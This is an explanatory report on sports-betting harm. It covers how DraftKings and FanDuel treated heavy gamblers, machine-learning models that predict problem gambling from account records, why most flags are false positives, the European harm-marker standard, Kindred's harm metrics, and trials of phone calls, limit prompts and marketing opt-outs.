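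If anyone at DraftKings had noticed that a reporter was gambling like this, they would presumably have been careful with him, so ordinary customers might fare worse, though it is more likely that nobody checked who he was. He was depositing money at a rate of about $140,000 a year, which ought to raise questions about how a reporter could afford it.

Yet DraftKings' defence makes the test more informative than a single case usually is. Kalani said the system "worked the way it was supposed to" and that Pearson had triggered none of the indicators that lead to a manual review. She noted that he often played late but not between 1:30 and 5:30 a.m. If his treatment followed from the company's rules rather than a mistake, other customers with the same pattern should expect similar treatment.

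Kalani said DraftKings closes accounts based on betting history "all the time", but the company would not say how many accounts it had closed. In October Robins, the chief executive, said he had looked through Pearson's betting history and was "pretty proud" of how DraftKings had handled it. Five days later the company closed Pearson's account, hours after he sent it questions for another article. He had not bet for months and had 94 cents left in the account. DraftKings did not explain the decision.

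### Joe Early

Pearson was betting ProPublica's money and could stop when the test ended, but Joe Early, the restaurant manager whom ProPublica profiled in December 2026, was addicted to gambling. He wagered more than $1 million with DraftKings over two years, and he lost his home, his job and relationships because of his gambling.

Soon after he joined, a representative contacted him three times to invite him into the VIP scheme. Early reached diamond, the second-highest tier, and ProPublica reports that he increased his betting to get there. In spring 2025 DraftKings took him to the Boston Celtics' arena, where he played on the court and had dinner with former players. Pearson had hoped for rewards like these but never became attached to them, so his test could not measure how much they encourage someone to keep betting.

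Early's case also suggests that the warnings had little effect because he did not notice them. He received nearly 300 messages, about three a week, but does not remember any of them interrupting his betting. He said he was being "pummeled with promos at the same time". His memory may be unreliable, and some of the messages may have been routine emails.

### FanDuel's VIPs and safeguards

FanDuel did not offer Pearson VIP status during his week there, and one night it interrupted him six times to show how long he had played and how much he had wagered. That is a better result than DraftKings', but a week is too short to conclude that FanDuel treats heavy losers differently.

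Other customers' experiences suggest that it often does not. Louis Ruggiero, a recovering gambling addict, told CBS News that FanDuel and two other companies offered to make him a VIP after he lost $100,000 in three months. Terry Thompson lost $1.5 million with FanDuel, and his VIP host sent him a personal video from the baseball star Bryce Harper, according to The Inquirer's *FanDuel sent a personal message from Phillies star Bryce Harper* (2026).

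The case of Esteban Ruiz-Haynes, a salesman and FanDuel VIP, is less clear. He bets $80,000 to $120,000 a year, about as much as he earns, but at the British margin of 8.7% his expected loss would be only about $7,000 to $10,400. It is more worrying that he sometimes stakes a week's pay on one game and lives on instant noodles if he loses.

A former FanDuel employee told CBS News that the company's approach was "less about cutting them off than slowing them down". Joe Maloney, head of the Sports Betting Alliance, an industry group, said cases like Ruggiero's are outliers and that customers can set their own limits.

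Unlike DraftKings, FanDuel publishes national figures. It says that in 2025 it and its parent company spent $158 million on responsible gaming, and that its staff carried out 58,000 manual account reviews and removed 5,700 people because of their gambling. FanDuel has about 18 million customers, so it removed roughly one in 3,200. Most people with a gambling problem may need something milder than removal, but manual reviews were rare too. They covered at most about 0.3% of customers, roughly half the share of Massachusetts bettors whose stakes operators had limited.

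## Predicting gambling problems from betting records: studies in Canada and Australia

An operator with 18 million accounts, such as FanDuel, cannot review them all by hand and needs software to select the ones staff should examine. DraftKings shelved its predictive models without publishing any results, but academic researchers have published theirs. Models that use only account data typically reach an AUROC of about 0.75, which means they rank a customer with a gambling problem above one without about three times out of four. Because gambling problems are rare, most of the customers such a model flags do not have one, so the model is accurate enough only for some purposes.

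### Building a detection model

An analyst trains a harm model on past customers whose outcomes are known and tests it on others. The results depend heavily on the choice of label and threshold. The label is the outcome the model learns to predict, such as self-exclusion or a PGSI score of 8 or more. The threshold is the score at which the model flags a customer. Lowering it raises the model's sensitivity, the share of people with a problem whom it flags, but reduces its specificity, the share of everyone else whom it does not flag.

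The model's inputs, called features, are measures such as deposits per day or average session length. Deposits are easy to count, but loss chasing is much harder to measure because it can take several forms. Edson, Louderback and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Loss Chasing among Online Gamblers*, measured it through bet size, betting odds and the time between bets, using the records of 36,331 sports bettors and 34,596 fantasy sports players. A bettor who keeps the same stake after a loss but switches to long odds may be chasing, and a feature based on bet size alone would not detect this.

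Percy, Franca and colleagues compared four machine learning methods on 845 online gamblers in *Predicting Online Gambling Self-Exclusion* (2016), an early study involving City University London. The best method classified 87% of them correctly, against a baseline of 52%. That result needs careful reading, because the researchers had balanced their data so that about half the cases were self-excluders, whereas fewer than 1% of the gamblers in the original records had self-excluded. The same method's AUROC of 0.79, mentioned earlier, is good but much less striking. Two of the paper's four authors worked for BetBuddy, a company that sells this kind of analysis.

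### The PlayNow study

PlayNow.com is an online gambling site owned by the Canadian province of British Columbia. *Using machine learning to predict self-exclusion status in online gamblers* (Finkenwirth, MacDonald and colleagues, 2020) uses records from the site's casino section from October 2014 to September 2015. The records covered 30,902 customers and more than 575 million bets, mostly on slots and table games.

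The researchers used self-exclusion as their label. After they dropped customers with fewer than 200 bets, they had 2,157 self-excluders and 17,526 others. They described each customer with 20 features, which covered how often the customer gambled, how much they staked, and how far both varied between sessions. A session was any run of bets with no gap longer than 30 minutes.

Their main model was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, each a sequence of yes-or-no tests. One tree might first separate customers who average more than 300 bets a session from those who do not, then divide each group by how much they stake, and so on until each group contains mostly self-excluders or mostly other customers. A single tree tends to pick up chance patterns in its training data. A random forest therefore builds hundreds of trees, each from a different random sample of customers and features,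 and averages their predictions. The chance patterns differ from tree to tree, so averaging largely cancels them out.

The researchers divided the customers into ten groups, trained the random forest on nine and tested it on the tenth. They repeated this until they had tested the model on every group. The average AUROC was 0.75.

The researchers then chose the threshold that maximised the difference between the share of self-excluders flagged and the share of other customers flagged. At that threshold, the model had a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 65%. These rates imply that it flagged about 1,490 self-excluders in the study, missed about 670 and flagged about 6,130 other customers. Only about a fifth of the flagged customers were therefore self-excluders, even though self-excluders made up 11% of the sample, a much larger share than most operators would see.

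The choice of threshold was partly arbitrary. When the researchers plotted everyone's risk scores, they found no natural break between a high-risk group and the rest. An operator that divides its customers into green, amber and red has to choose the cut-offs itself.

Finkenwirth and her colleagues also ran logistic regression, an older statistical method that adds up weighted features. With all 20 features, its AUROC was 0.39, which is worse than guessing, probably because many of the features overlapped. A customer with many sessions, for example, also has many days of gambling. When the researchers cut the list to six features that overlapped little, logistic regression scored 0.69 and the random forest 0.70. In *Using machine-learning algorithms to predict self-reported problem gambling*, Auer and Griffiths (2026) also found that logistic regression and random forests were the most effective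 of the methods they tried. A decades-old method therefore does about as well once someone has chosen sensible inputs, which weakens an operator's claim that it lacks the technology to detect harm.

### What set the self-excluders apart

The PlayNow averages suggest that self-excluders differed from other customers less in how often they gambled than in what happened once they started:

| Average per customer | Self-excluders | Other customers |
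|---|---|---|
| Days gambled in the year | 48 | 59 |
| Bets per session | 326 | 212 |
| Session length | 50 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Money bet per session | C$1,346 | C$618 |
| Net loss per session | C$72 | C$33 |
| Net loss in the year | C$3,926 | C$2,818 |
| Bonus money bet in the year | C$79 | C$71 |

The 0.75 in the first row may overstate the model's ability to predict self-exclusion. The researchers counted anyone with a record of self-exclusion, whether it began during the year or had already expired. Some of these customers gambled on fewer days because the site had barred them for part of the year. A model can learn to recognise that gap, which would improve its score in the study but would not help it find people who have not yet self-excluded. The published results don't show how much of the 0.75 comes from this. A stricter test would train the model on earlier records and check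 whether it could predict who self-excluded later.

The strongest single signal in the six-feature model was the variance in money bet per session, a measure of how much a customer's total stakes change from one session to the next. Suppose one customer stakes $100 in each of five sessions, while another stakes $20 in four sessions and $420 in the fifth. Both average $100, but the variance is 0 for the first and 25,600 for the second:

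(4 × 80² + 320²) ÷ 5 = 25,600

Finkenwirth and her colleagues suggest that high variance may reflect loss chasing or binges, in which a customer occasionally loses control. It could also reflect paydays. These explanations are plausible, but variance depends on the size of stakes as well as their steadiness. A customer who doubled every stake would quadruple the variance, so some of the signal may come from self-excluders betting more.

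Variance's share of the predictive signal also depends on the model. It was 32% in the model with six features, where an equal share would be 17%. In the full model with 20 features, it was 8%, the same as for average money bet per session, and an equal share would be 5%. The features in the full model overlap, so the signal is split among them. Variance is one of the more useful features in both models, but it does not dominate.

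Rankings like these help an operator explain how its model works in general, but not why a particular customer got a high score. Some newer systems try to explain individual scores. *Online Gambling Detection Systems*, a systematic review, describes one by Le Grand that calculates how much each feature contributed to a customer's score, then uses a large language model to write a readable justification. A clear explanation would help staff and customers challenge a mistake, but it would not make the score more accurate.

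### Matching Australian accounts to survey answers

In *Predicting problem gambling among online sports and race bettors* (2025), Heirene, Zhang and colleagues at the University of Sydney surveyed 1,470 customers of two Australian betting sites and matched their answers to their account records. The survey included the PGSI, and the main models predicted who scored 8 or more, a label that does not depend on customers asking the operator to bar them.

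XGBoost performed best of the five methods tested. It also uses decision trees, but builds them one after another, with each new tree correcting errors left by the earlier ones. With account data alone, it reached an AUROC of about 0.75, the same as the PlayNow forest, even though the country, products and label were different. The most useful account features were the customer's age, deposits per active day, average stake and days since the last bet.

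Models that used betting records from the 30 days before the survey did about as well as models that used six months of records. The University of Sydney's *Predicting problem gambling among online sports and race bettors*, a summary of the research, concludes that operators could apply such models soon after a customer registers. The evidence doesn't fully support this, because the study tested the 30 days before each person answered a survey, and an established customer's recent month may be more revealing than a newcomer's first. Still, operators don't need to wait until they have years of records before using such models.

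The larger gain came from asking customers questions:

| Information given to the model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Account data only | 0.752 |
| Account data and number of gambling accounts held | 0.758 |
| Account data and satisfaction with gambling | 0.837 |
| Account data and both answers | 0.850 |

Almost all of the improvement came from the satisfaction question, which makes sense given what people mean by satisfaction. In separate research at the University of Sydney, satisfied gamblers spoke of winning, excitement and keeping to a limit, while less satisfied ones spoke of harms such as ruined relationships. But the PGSI also includes questions about the consequences of gambling, so the satisfaction question overlaps with the label. Part of the increase from 0.752 to 0.837 may therefore come from people giving consistent answers within one survey.

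This overlap matters less to an operator than to a scientist trying to understand addiction. One question about satisfaction is quicker to answer than nine about symptoms, and it does not feel like a medical test. Getting honest answers is harder. Customers in a research study have little to lose by admitting that they are unhappy with their gambling, but if they knew that the answer could end their bonuses, some would say they were satisfied. British VIPs had a similar reason to hide gambling problems from the operators that rewarded them.

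Across the models, sensitivity was 65% to 76%, specificity 71% to 84%, and overall accuracy 71% to 81%. Between 33% and 50% of the customers flagged as high risk were in fact high risk, compared with about a fifth for PlayNow. Much of this difference is due to the higher proportion of problem gamblers in the Australian sample. The Australian results imply that roughly a sixth to a fifth of the people surveyed scored 8 or more, several times the 4.0% among British adults who had gambled in the past year.

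The International Center for Responsible Gaming paid for part of the research with money from Bally's Corporation, a gambling company. The researchers registered their plan in advance and published their code, which limits how far a funder could have influenced the results. They could not publish the customers' data.

### What each label misses

A model trained to predict self-exclusion identifies people who resemble self-excluders, some of whom left for reasons other than a gambling problem, such as annoyance with the site.

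The largest British study of the subject was PwC's *Remote Gambling Research* (2017), which the charity GambleAware commissioned. PwC surveyed customers of four large operators and matched about 10,000 responses to account records. It found that 80% of respondents who considered themselves problem gamblers had never self-excluded, and that only 31% of all respondents who had self-excluded considered themselves problem gamblers.

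The 31% seems to contradict research in British Columbia, where 74% of 269 self-excluders scored as problem gamblers on the PGSI. Much of the difference probably comes from what the two studies asked. The Canadian study gave a scored questionnaire to people enrolled in the self-exclusion programme. PwC asked people whether they saw themselves as problem gamblers, which someone with a serious problem might deny, and it included people who had self-excluded in the past and might have recovered. The Canadian figure is the better guide to whether self-excluders tend to have gambling problems. PwC's 80% is a bigger problem for using self-exclusion as a label, because it suggests that the training data would label most people with gambling problems as harmless players.

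If a PlayNow customer with a serious gambling problem had never self-excluded, the study counted a flag on that account as a mistake. Some of the 6,130 apparent errors were therefore probably correct flags.

The PGSI avoids this difficulty, but its results depend on who answers the survey. PwC contacted more than 160,000 customers, and *Behavioural Tracking and Profiling Studies Involving Objective Data Derived from Online Operators* reports a final sample of 10,635, a response rate below 7%. An earlier study of an online casino, *Using artificial intelligence algorithms to predict self-reported problem gambling* (Auer and Griffiths, 2022), found that 248 of 945 players, or 26%, scored 8 or more. That is high even for online casino players, who have more gambling problems than the general public, so people with problems were probably more likely to respond. Perhaps they found the subject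 more interesting, or visited the site often enough to see the invitation.

The PGSI also covers the past year, while an account feature may cover only the past month. A customer who chased losses in the spring but stopped in June could still score 10 in November. The model would then be trained to treat the customer's current, moderate betting as a sign of a problem.

Other researchers avoid both labels. Sándor and Bakó (2024), in *Unmasking Risky Habits*, used software to group customers by their behaviour, labelled some of them as problem gamblers based on those groups, and trained a second model to recognise them in real time. This method labels every customer, including those who never answer surveys. But the labels come from the same betting records as the predictions, so high accuracy mainly shows that the second model can reproduce the first one's groups. Showing that the people in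 the risky group were being harmed would still require outside evidence.

None of these labels is a clinical diagnosis, and *Online Gambling Detection Systems* notes that studies in this field rely on proxies throughout. Researchers can best address this by checking a model against several proxies. If customers with high scores are more likely to self-exclude, to score 8 or more on the PGSI and to complain that they cannot stop, the model is probably detecting harm rather than a quirk of one label.

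### Gambling on other sites

About three-quarters of the problem gamblers in PwC's survey used more than one gambling site. PwC thought this could explain some of its model's mistakes, especially among people who appeared to bet very little.

The Australian results suggest that asking customers how many accounts they hold solves little of the problem. Adding this answer alone raised the AUROC from 0.752 to 0.758. The number doesn't show what customers do with their other accounts, and a careful bettor who compares odds may well have six. Sharing actual losses between operators would be more informative, but it would also give sensitive data to companies that might want to use it for marketing.

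*Predicting self-exclusion among online gamblers* used data from several operators and countries, and found that its models made reasonable predictions for countries not in the training data. Useful features included frequent deposits within a session, multiple payment methods and play on several types of game, none of which depends directly on how much money a customer has. Frequent use of responsible gambling tools, including earlier self-exclusions, was also predictive, but this is less impressive because a model that relies on previous self-exclusion mostly finds people who have already asked for help.

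### Why most flags are wrong

The PlayNow and Australian samples contained far more people with problems than an ordinary customer base. Suppose an operator has 10,000 customers and 3% of them, or 300, have a gambling problem. It uses a model with a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 75%, which is about as good as the published models based on account data. The model correctly flags 225 people:

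300 × 0.75 = 225

It also flags a quarter of the 9,700 customers who have no gambling problem:

9,700 × 0.25 = 2,425

The operator now has a list of 2,650 people, of whom about 8% have a gambling problem. The model misclassifies only a quarter of the people with a gambling problem and a quarter of those without one, but the second group is 32 times larger.

How many flags are right depends as much on how common the problem is as on the model. The next table applies the same 75% rates to different groups:

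| Share of customers affected | Where such a share might occur | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Self-exclusion in the data that Percy and colleagues used, at most | 3% |
| 3% | An ordinary customer base | 8% |
| 11% | The PlayNow sample | 27% |
| 26% | Auer and Griffiths' survey in 2022 | 51% |

A company that sells detection software could truthfully report that half of the people it flagged in a survey sample had gambling problems, even if fewer than one in ten of those it flagged among a client's ordinary customers did. To judge such a figure, a buyer needs to know what share of the test sample had a gambling problem.

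If 300 of 10,000 customers (3%) have gambling problems, a model that catches three-quarters of them can wrongly flag only 225 of the other 9,700 for half its flags to be correct, which requires a specificity of 97.7%. None of the PlayNow or Australian models with a sensitivity above 60% came close to that specificity.

About 1% of the 7,350 unflagged customers have a gambling problem, so a flagged customer is about eight times as likely to have one as an unflagged customer. Some of the wrongly flagged customers score just below the PGSI cutoff for a gambling problem. A person who scores 7 counts as a false positive, though they may already be losing sleep and borrowing money.

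### Matching the response to the error rate

There are 225 correct flags and 2,425 wrong ones, or about 11 wrong flags for every correct one. Taking an action for everyone on the list makes sense if it helps a person with a gambling problem more than 11 times as much as it harms a person without one. Whether it does depends on the action.

Stopping promotional offers passes this test easily. Customers without a gambling problem lose some free bets but can carry on gambling as before, while those with one may be spared an email that restarts a binge. The operator loses the most, because it gives up whatever the promotions would have earned from 2,650 people, but that is no reason to think customers are worse off.

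Such a score does not justify closing accounts. The operator would shut out 11 people without gambling problems for each problem gambler it found, and the problem gambler could open an account with a competitor the same day. Percy and colleagues warned operators against drawing absolute conclusions from their scores, because someone can behave like a self-excluder and still be gambling safely. The University of Sydney summary recommends using model outputs to guide proportionate support, not to label anyone a problem gambler.

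Between these extremes, the operator can use the score to choose which accounts to examine more closely. Suppose staff review all 2,650 flagged accounts and judge nine in ten correctly, both among people with a gambling problem and among those without. They would confirm about 203 of the 225 people with a problem and wrongly confirm about 243 of the others. The share of correct flags would rise from 8% to 46%. That would justify a phone call or a request to set a deposit limit, but it would be a poor basis for closing an account without other evidence, such as unpaid debts or a message from a worried relative.

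In 2017, PwC proposed 22 markers that an operator could combine into a risk score, starting with one week of data and becoming more accurate over three to six months. It also listed 39 daily triggers for harmful behaviour that needed an immediate response. Depending on the level of risk, operators would monitor customers, message them, limit them or freeze their accounts. The approach is sensible, but trials would be needed to establish whether these responses help people.

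### How accurate gamblers want the models to be

In *Online Gamblers' Preferences for Performance and Fairness in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Murch, French and Kairouz (2025) asked 107 Canadian online gamblers to judge 36 imaginary detection tools. Each tool came with a chart of how often it missed people with gambling problems and how often it flagged people without them. The tools that participants were likely to consider ready for use averaged 74% sensitivity and 69% specificity. Most of the published models that Murch and colleagues compared with these figures fell short of them.

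The PlayNow random forest misses both targets, at 69% and 65%. The Australian models all meet the specificity target, and the better ones also meet the sensitivity target. However, the targets are averages across the tools that participants found acceptable, so participants must have been willing to accept some tools that performed worse.

A bigger weakness is that the charts did not show how rare gambling problems are, which the researchers left out to keep the task simple. The model in the 10,000-customer example would meet both targets, but someone who learned that 92% of its flags were wrong might judge it more harshly. They might also accept the errors if a flag only meant fewer emails. The participants imagined a tool that helped counsellors reach people in trouble, and their answers may not apply to one that restricts accounts.

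Participants also cared about fairness between age groups, and rated tools lower when the charts showed more mistakes for older or younger people, even if overall performance was the same. This raises a concern about the Australian models, in which age was among the strongest predictors. Younger gamblers tend to have more problems, so using age makes the model more accurate overall, but it may also flag a careful 22-year-old for betting that would attract no attention from a 55-year-old. An operator can check for this by comparing error rates across age groups, and could set different thresholds if they differ.

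### The European standard on markers of harm

Operators in Europe now have a common list of what to monitor. The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) approved a standard on markers of harm, EN 18144, on 26 October 2025 and published it the following month. According to CEN's *Online gambling*, an operator must analyse at least nine markers:

- the volume of stakes, speed of play and losses
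- deposits and cancelled withdrawals
- time spent gambling and the products used
- contact that the customer starts, and use of responsible gambling tools

Cancelled withdrawals are one marker of gambling problems that a monthly total does not show. A customer who asks to withdraw £500 and then cancels the request to keep playing has the same total deposits as if they had never made the request.

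The operator must compare customers with other people and with their own usual behaviour on each marker, and must also consider the markers together. If it uses machine learning, it must make all the markers available to the software, but the trained model need not use them all. According to the standard, any limit will produce false positives, since some people can afford to gamble heavily and others have just had a pay rise.

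National standards bodies in 34 countries, including Britain, had to adopt EN 18144 by May 2026. Slovenia's version is dated January 2026, and BSI, Britain's standards body, lists the document in *Online gambling*. Adoption makes it a national standard but not a law, so operators can ignore it unless their regulator chooses to require it. The European Gaming and Betting Association, the trade body that proposed the standard in 2022, said its members were already applying many parts of it, according to SBC News (2026).

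The standard contains no thresholds and no rules about what to do for a customer who appears to be at risk, perhaps because an industry group proposed it. Sky could have analysed all nine markers for RTM, kept triggers that he could never reach and still complied. CEN concedes that following the document does not guarantee a good responsible gambling policy. But the standard does make it harder for an operator to claim that it never analysed the data, which could matter in Britain if courts have to decide whether a company had "grounds to know" that someone was a problem gambler.

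The gaps leave operators plenty of room to differ. *What do they say they are doing?*, published in December 2025, examined the plans that 52 Swedish operators had written to meet their duty of care. Fifteen described in-house tracking systems, and most sorted customers into three or four risk levels. Some of the weaker plans defined risk inconsistently or stated good intentions without explaining what the company would do.

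Even basic measurements vary. Under the European standard, a session ends after five minutes without a bet, while the PlayNow researchers allowed 30 minutes. A customer who pauses for ten minutes therefore has two sessions under the first definition and one under the second, which changes the number of bets per session and the variance between them. *The Need for Benchmarks to Advance AI-Enabled Player Risk Detection in Gambling* (2025) argues that the field needs a shared framework for testing models. At present, an operator can announce that its system is 87% accurate without saying which customers it tested, what label it used or how many of them had a gambling problem.

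## After a customer is flagged: Kindred's figures and trials of messages and stopped marketing

Flagging a customer helps only if the operator then acts. Kindred, a large European operator whose nine brands included Unibet and 32Red, published two figures every quarter as evidence that its actions worked: the share of its revenue that came from high-risk customers, and the share of flagged customers who improved after it stepped in. Neither figure can show whether Kindred helped anyone, which takes randomised trials. The evidence from such trials is strongest for phone calls to people who have lost a lot, promising for stopping marketing, and poor for prompts to set a deposit limit.

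### How Kindred flagged customers

In written evidence to a British parliamentary committee in February 2023, Kindred Group described its Player Safety Early Detection System. The software combined four kinds of information:

- a behaviour score based on the criteria that psychiatrists use to diagnose gambling disorder
- a financial score, which drew on the customer's transactions and on data from the credit reference agency TransUnion
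- patterns of play, such as session times, deposits, choice of products and use of safer gambling tools
- personal details such as age and location

It then rated each customer as no risk, low risk, medium risk or high risk. Kindred counted everything it earned from high-risk customers as revenue from harmful gambling. It said it was the first operator to publish such a figure and invited the committee to examine the system.

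### The quarterly figures

Kindred originally aimed to bring that revenue to zero by the end of 2023, according to Kindred Group's *Kindred's revenue from harmful gambling 3.3 per cent in the third quarter* (2021). The later figures in this table come from Kindred Group's *Kindred continues its tailored approach to de-risk customers* (2022) and *Kindred reports on revenue from harmful gambling in the third quarter 2023* (2023).

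| Quarter | Share of revenue from high-risk customers | Flagged customers who improved |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2020 | 4.3% | 75.7% |
| Q2 2021 | 4.3% | 76.9% |
| Q3 2021 | 3.3% | 64.9% |
| Q2 2022 | 3.3% | 84.7% |
| Q4 2022 | 3.5% | 82.1% |
| Q3 2023 | 3.3% | 86.7% |

Three months before the deadline, the share of revenue was the same as it had been two years earlier. By then Kindred still stated the aim of zero in its releases but no longer gave a date. The French lottery company FDJ bought Kindred in October 2024, and it is unclear whether the quarterly figures continued under the new owner.

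Part of the rise in the improvement rate may come from a new definition. Kindred judged improvement only by financial indicators until early 2022, when it added behavioural ones, according to iGaming Capital's *Kindred reports decrease to 3.3% harmful gambling revenue in Q1 2022* (2022). The revenue figures also changed after publication. Kindred Group's *Kindred's revenue from harmful gambling decreased to 3.0 per cent* (2023) put the share of revenue from harmful gambling at 3.0% for the first quarter of 2023, but a table published later that year put it at 3.3%.

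### Why the threshold matters so much

Kindred used the figure of about 3% to rebut the claim that gambling companies depend on problem gamblers. But the figure depends on where the company draws the line between medium and high risk. For example, an operator with revenue of £100 million might score its customers from 0 to 100, and earn £3 million from those above 90 and £7 million from those between 80 and 90. For the same customer behaviour, it would report that 3% of its revenue came from harmful gambling if "high risk" started at 90, and 10% if it started at 80.

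A better detection system would also make the company look worse, because it would find harmful gambling that the old one missed. An operator that publishes this measure and promises to reduce it therefore has a reason not to improve its detection. There is no sign in the published figures that Kindred manipulated its threshold, but outsiders could not check.

Kindred Group's customer figures also give reason to doubt that the 3% of revenue covers most of the harm. The company said in the same evidence that 97% of its customers always gamble safely. If the other 3% supply only 3% of revenue, they lose no more than the average customer, whereas people with gambling problems in the Finnish survey spent nearly seven times the average. Kindred's high-risk group probably included only some of its customers with gambling problems, or the revenue figure included only their losses after the system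 had flagged them.

### Why flagged customers improve without help

Many of the flagged customers counted in Kindred's 86.7% improvement rate would have improved anyway. A customer might lose about £100 in nine weeks out of ten and £500 in the tenth. A system that flags anyone who loses more than £400 in a week would flag this customer only after a bad week, and nine times out of ten the next week would be better. If all flagged customers were like this, the operator could do nothing and still report that 90% had improved.

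Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It affects any group selected for being extreme, because part of what made its members extreme was temporary. The effect is larger when the operator selects people based on a short period, such as a day or a week, and when it measures actual losses, which depend on luck.

An operator can deal with this by randomly choosing which flagged customers to contact, then comparing them with the rest. If leaving high-risk people without help seems wrong, the operator can give everyone some help and randomly vary the kind. It could also compare customers just above the threshold with those just below it. If a score of 80 triggers a phone call, customers who score 79 and 81 should be nearly identical except for the call.

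In *Real world trial*, an analysis for the gambling technology company Playtech, Sarkar (2026) studied 7,809 high-risk customers of three brands. Staff tried to phone each customer, sent up to three messages if they got no answer, and imposed a monthly loss limit on anyone they still could not contact. Losses per gambling day were 45% lower in the five days after contact than in the five days before. Over 15 days the fall was 36%, and 95% of customers had gambled again. The trial had no untreated group, so it cannot show how much of the fall came from the contact and how much from bad spells ending on their own.

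### Phone calls to the biggest losers

The best evidence that contacting customers works comes from Norsk Tipping, Norway's state gambling company, which phones the customers who have lost most to ask whether they want to cut down. Jonsson, a psychologist who worked with the company, notes that operators usually regard such customers as VIPs.

*Reaching out to big losers leads to sustained reductions in gambling* (Jonsson, Hodgins and colleagues, 2020) tested the calls in a trial of 3,009 customers from the 0.5% who had lost the most in a year. Their average loss was 88,197 kroner, then about €9,500. The researchers put them in groups of three, matched by same sex and similar age and losses, and randomly assigned one person in each group to a phone call, one to a letter and one to no contact.

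The calls lasted six minutes on average. Staff asked customers to guess how much they had lost in the past year, offered to tell them the true figure, and encouraged them to reflect on it. They then explained how to set limits or take a break, and helped anyone who wanted to. The letter covered the same topics.

The main outcome was theoretical loss, or expected loss, which leaves out luck. Over the next 12 months it fell by 30% among people who took the call, 13% among those who got the letter and 7% among those nobody contacted.

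Without a control group, an operator would have mistaken the 7% fall for an effect of its own intervention. The fall was fairly small because the researchers had selected people on a whole year of losses. An operator that flags customers after one week of heavy losses should expect a much larger fall without any intervention. Compared with the untreated group, the call reduced theoretical loss by about a quarter and the letter by about 6%.

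These percentages come from the 596 groups in which the call and the letter both reached the right person. Staff failed to reach more than a third of the people they tried to phone, and those who answer may be more ready to change. The calls still worked better than no contact when the researchers counted everyone assigned to a call, so the effect is real even if 30% overstates it.

A commercial operator might not want to make such calls because they reduce revenue. Before the trial, participants' theoretical losses averaged about 5,500 kroner every four weeks, or 72,000 a year. The additional fall of 23 percentage points therefore cost Norsk Tipping roughly 16,500 kroner in expected revenue for each customer who took a six-minute call. But more than 93% of the people in the trial were still customers a year later.

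*Reaching Out to Big Losers* (Jonsson, Hodgins and colleagues, 2020) reports that 58% of heavy casino players seemed motivated to change by the end of the call, compared with 26% of heavy lottery players. Encouragingly for online casinos, the call also worked better than the letter for casino players, though not for lottery players.

### Weaker studies of operator contact

Sweden's state-owned operator, Svenska Spel, makes similar calls. *Motivational telephone intervention to risk gamblers by a state-owned gambling operator* (Hakansson, Franklin and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,420 customers whom staff reached with 1,504 who did not answer after three attempts. In the next four weeks, 10% of those reached set or lowered a limit, against 5% of the others, and 11% self-excluded, against 8%. This agrees with the Norwegian trial but is weaker evidence, because whether someone answered the phone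 was not random.

A more recent Norwegian study covers calls made between 2022 and 2024, including some to customers a tracking system had classed as high risk. According to a summary by Landauer, gambling fell after the calls, and new customers with high losses and people who had recently become high risk were among those who improved most. Customers with a long-standing high-risk classification improved least. Landauer suggests that the timing of a call may matter. Regression to the mean would also produce this pattern, since a recent spike in gambling is more likely to subside than a habit of several years. The study had no untreated group to separate the two explanations.

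The University of Bergen's *Effects of Proactive Calls*, a randomised trial that began in February 2026, should help show whether calling flagged customers makes a difference. It is due to include 195 customers of Norway's horse betting monopoly whom the operator's algorithm has flagged as high risk on at least five of the previous 30 days. Only some of them will get a call.

Calls also take staff time, so operators would prefer to send emails. *The Impact of Personalized Feedback Interventions by a Gambling Operator* found that Dutch online gamblers cut their spending about as much after an email as after a call. If that holds elsewhere, operators could contact far more people. However, the much weaker result for letters in Norway is a reason for caution.

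### Prompts to set a limit

Most online operators let customers limit their own deposits, and a prompt to do so costs almost nothing. Prompts clearly persuade people to set limits, but there is no good evidence that the prompts reduce losses.

Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring (2019), in *Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity*, followed 4,328 new slots customers of a publicly run operator in Finland's Åland Islands. The website randomly showed customers a prompt to set a deposit limit at registration, just before their first deposit or just after it, or showed them no prompt. Of those prompted at registration, 45% set a limit, compared with 6.5% of those not prompted. But over 90 days the prompted customers lost about as much as the unprompted ones, even among the 10% who gambled on the most days.

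One explanation is that customers could choose any limit and could raise or remove it after a week's delay. Around a third of those who set a limit later raised or removed it. Others had little need for a limit, since more than a quarter of all customers never came back after their first day.

The few customers who set a limit without a prompt lost more than those who set none. They had probably noticed that they were spending too much. An operator could use an unprompted limit as a marker of harm, but this difference in losses also makes simple comparisons between people with and without limits unreliable.

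In *Encouraging and evaluating limit-setting among on-line gamblers*, Heirene and Gainsbury describe a larger Australian trial, with 26,560 active bettors on four sites. Only 0.71% of those who received messages set a limit within five days, compared with 0.08% of those who did not, so the operators had to message about 160 people for each additional limit. The wording of the message made no difference. The response may have been low partly because Australian law already required sites to offer customers a limit, and everyone in the trial had turned it down. The most hopeful finding was that customers who set limits then bet less than those who did not. But the difficulty described above applies here too, because these customers chose to set limits, and people who have decided to cut down may do so with or without one.

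General education about gambling has done no better. Norsk Tipping randomly assigned 18,981 new casino customers to a video about mistaken gambling beliefs, a quiz about them, or neither. *Educational interventions for erroneous gambling beliefs among Norwegian online casino players* found no difference between the groups in how much they gambled or used safer gambling tools. The successful phone calls differed from all of these because they told customers how much they had lost and let them discuss it with a person.

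### Stopping direct marketing

Britain already requires operators to stop marketing to customers who show strong signs of harm. This helps only if the marketing makes people gamble more, and ordinary account data can't show whether it does. Kindred Group told Parliament that players without bonuses can have a higher tendency towards harm than players with them. That could be true even if bonuses are harmful, because an operator that withdraws bonuses from its riskiest customers moves them into the group without bonuses.

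*Direct gambling marketing, direct harm* (Rockloff, Browne and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run in Australia in 2023. The researchers recruited regular sports and race bettors who said they were willing to opt out of marketing. They randomly chose some of them, who had to opt out of emails, texts, app notifications and calls from every betting company they used and send proof, such as a screenshot. The others kept receiving marketing as usual.

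All 227 people in the final analysis reported on their betting every two days for two weeks. About half had moderate or severe gambling problems (a PGSI score of 3 or more). The harms came from a list of ten that included feeling distressed about betting.

| Average per two days | Opted out (96 people) | Marketing as usual (131 people) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bets placed | 1.37 | 1.78 | −23% |
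| Money bet | A$16.20 | A$26.50 | −39% |
| Harms reported | 0.25 | 0.77 | −67% |

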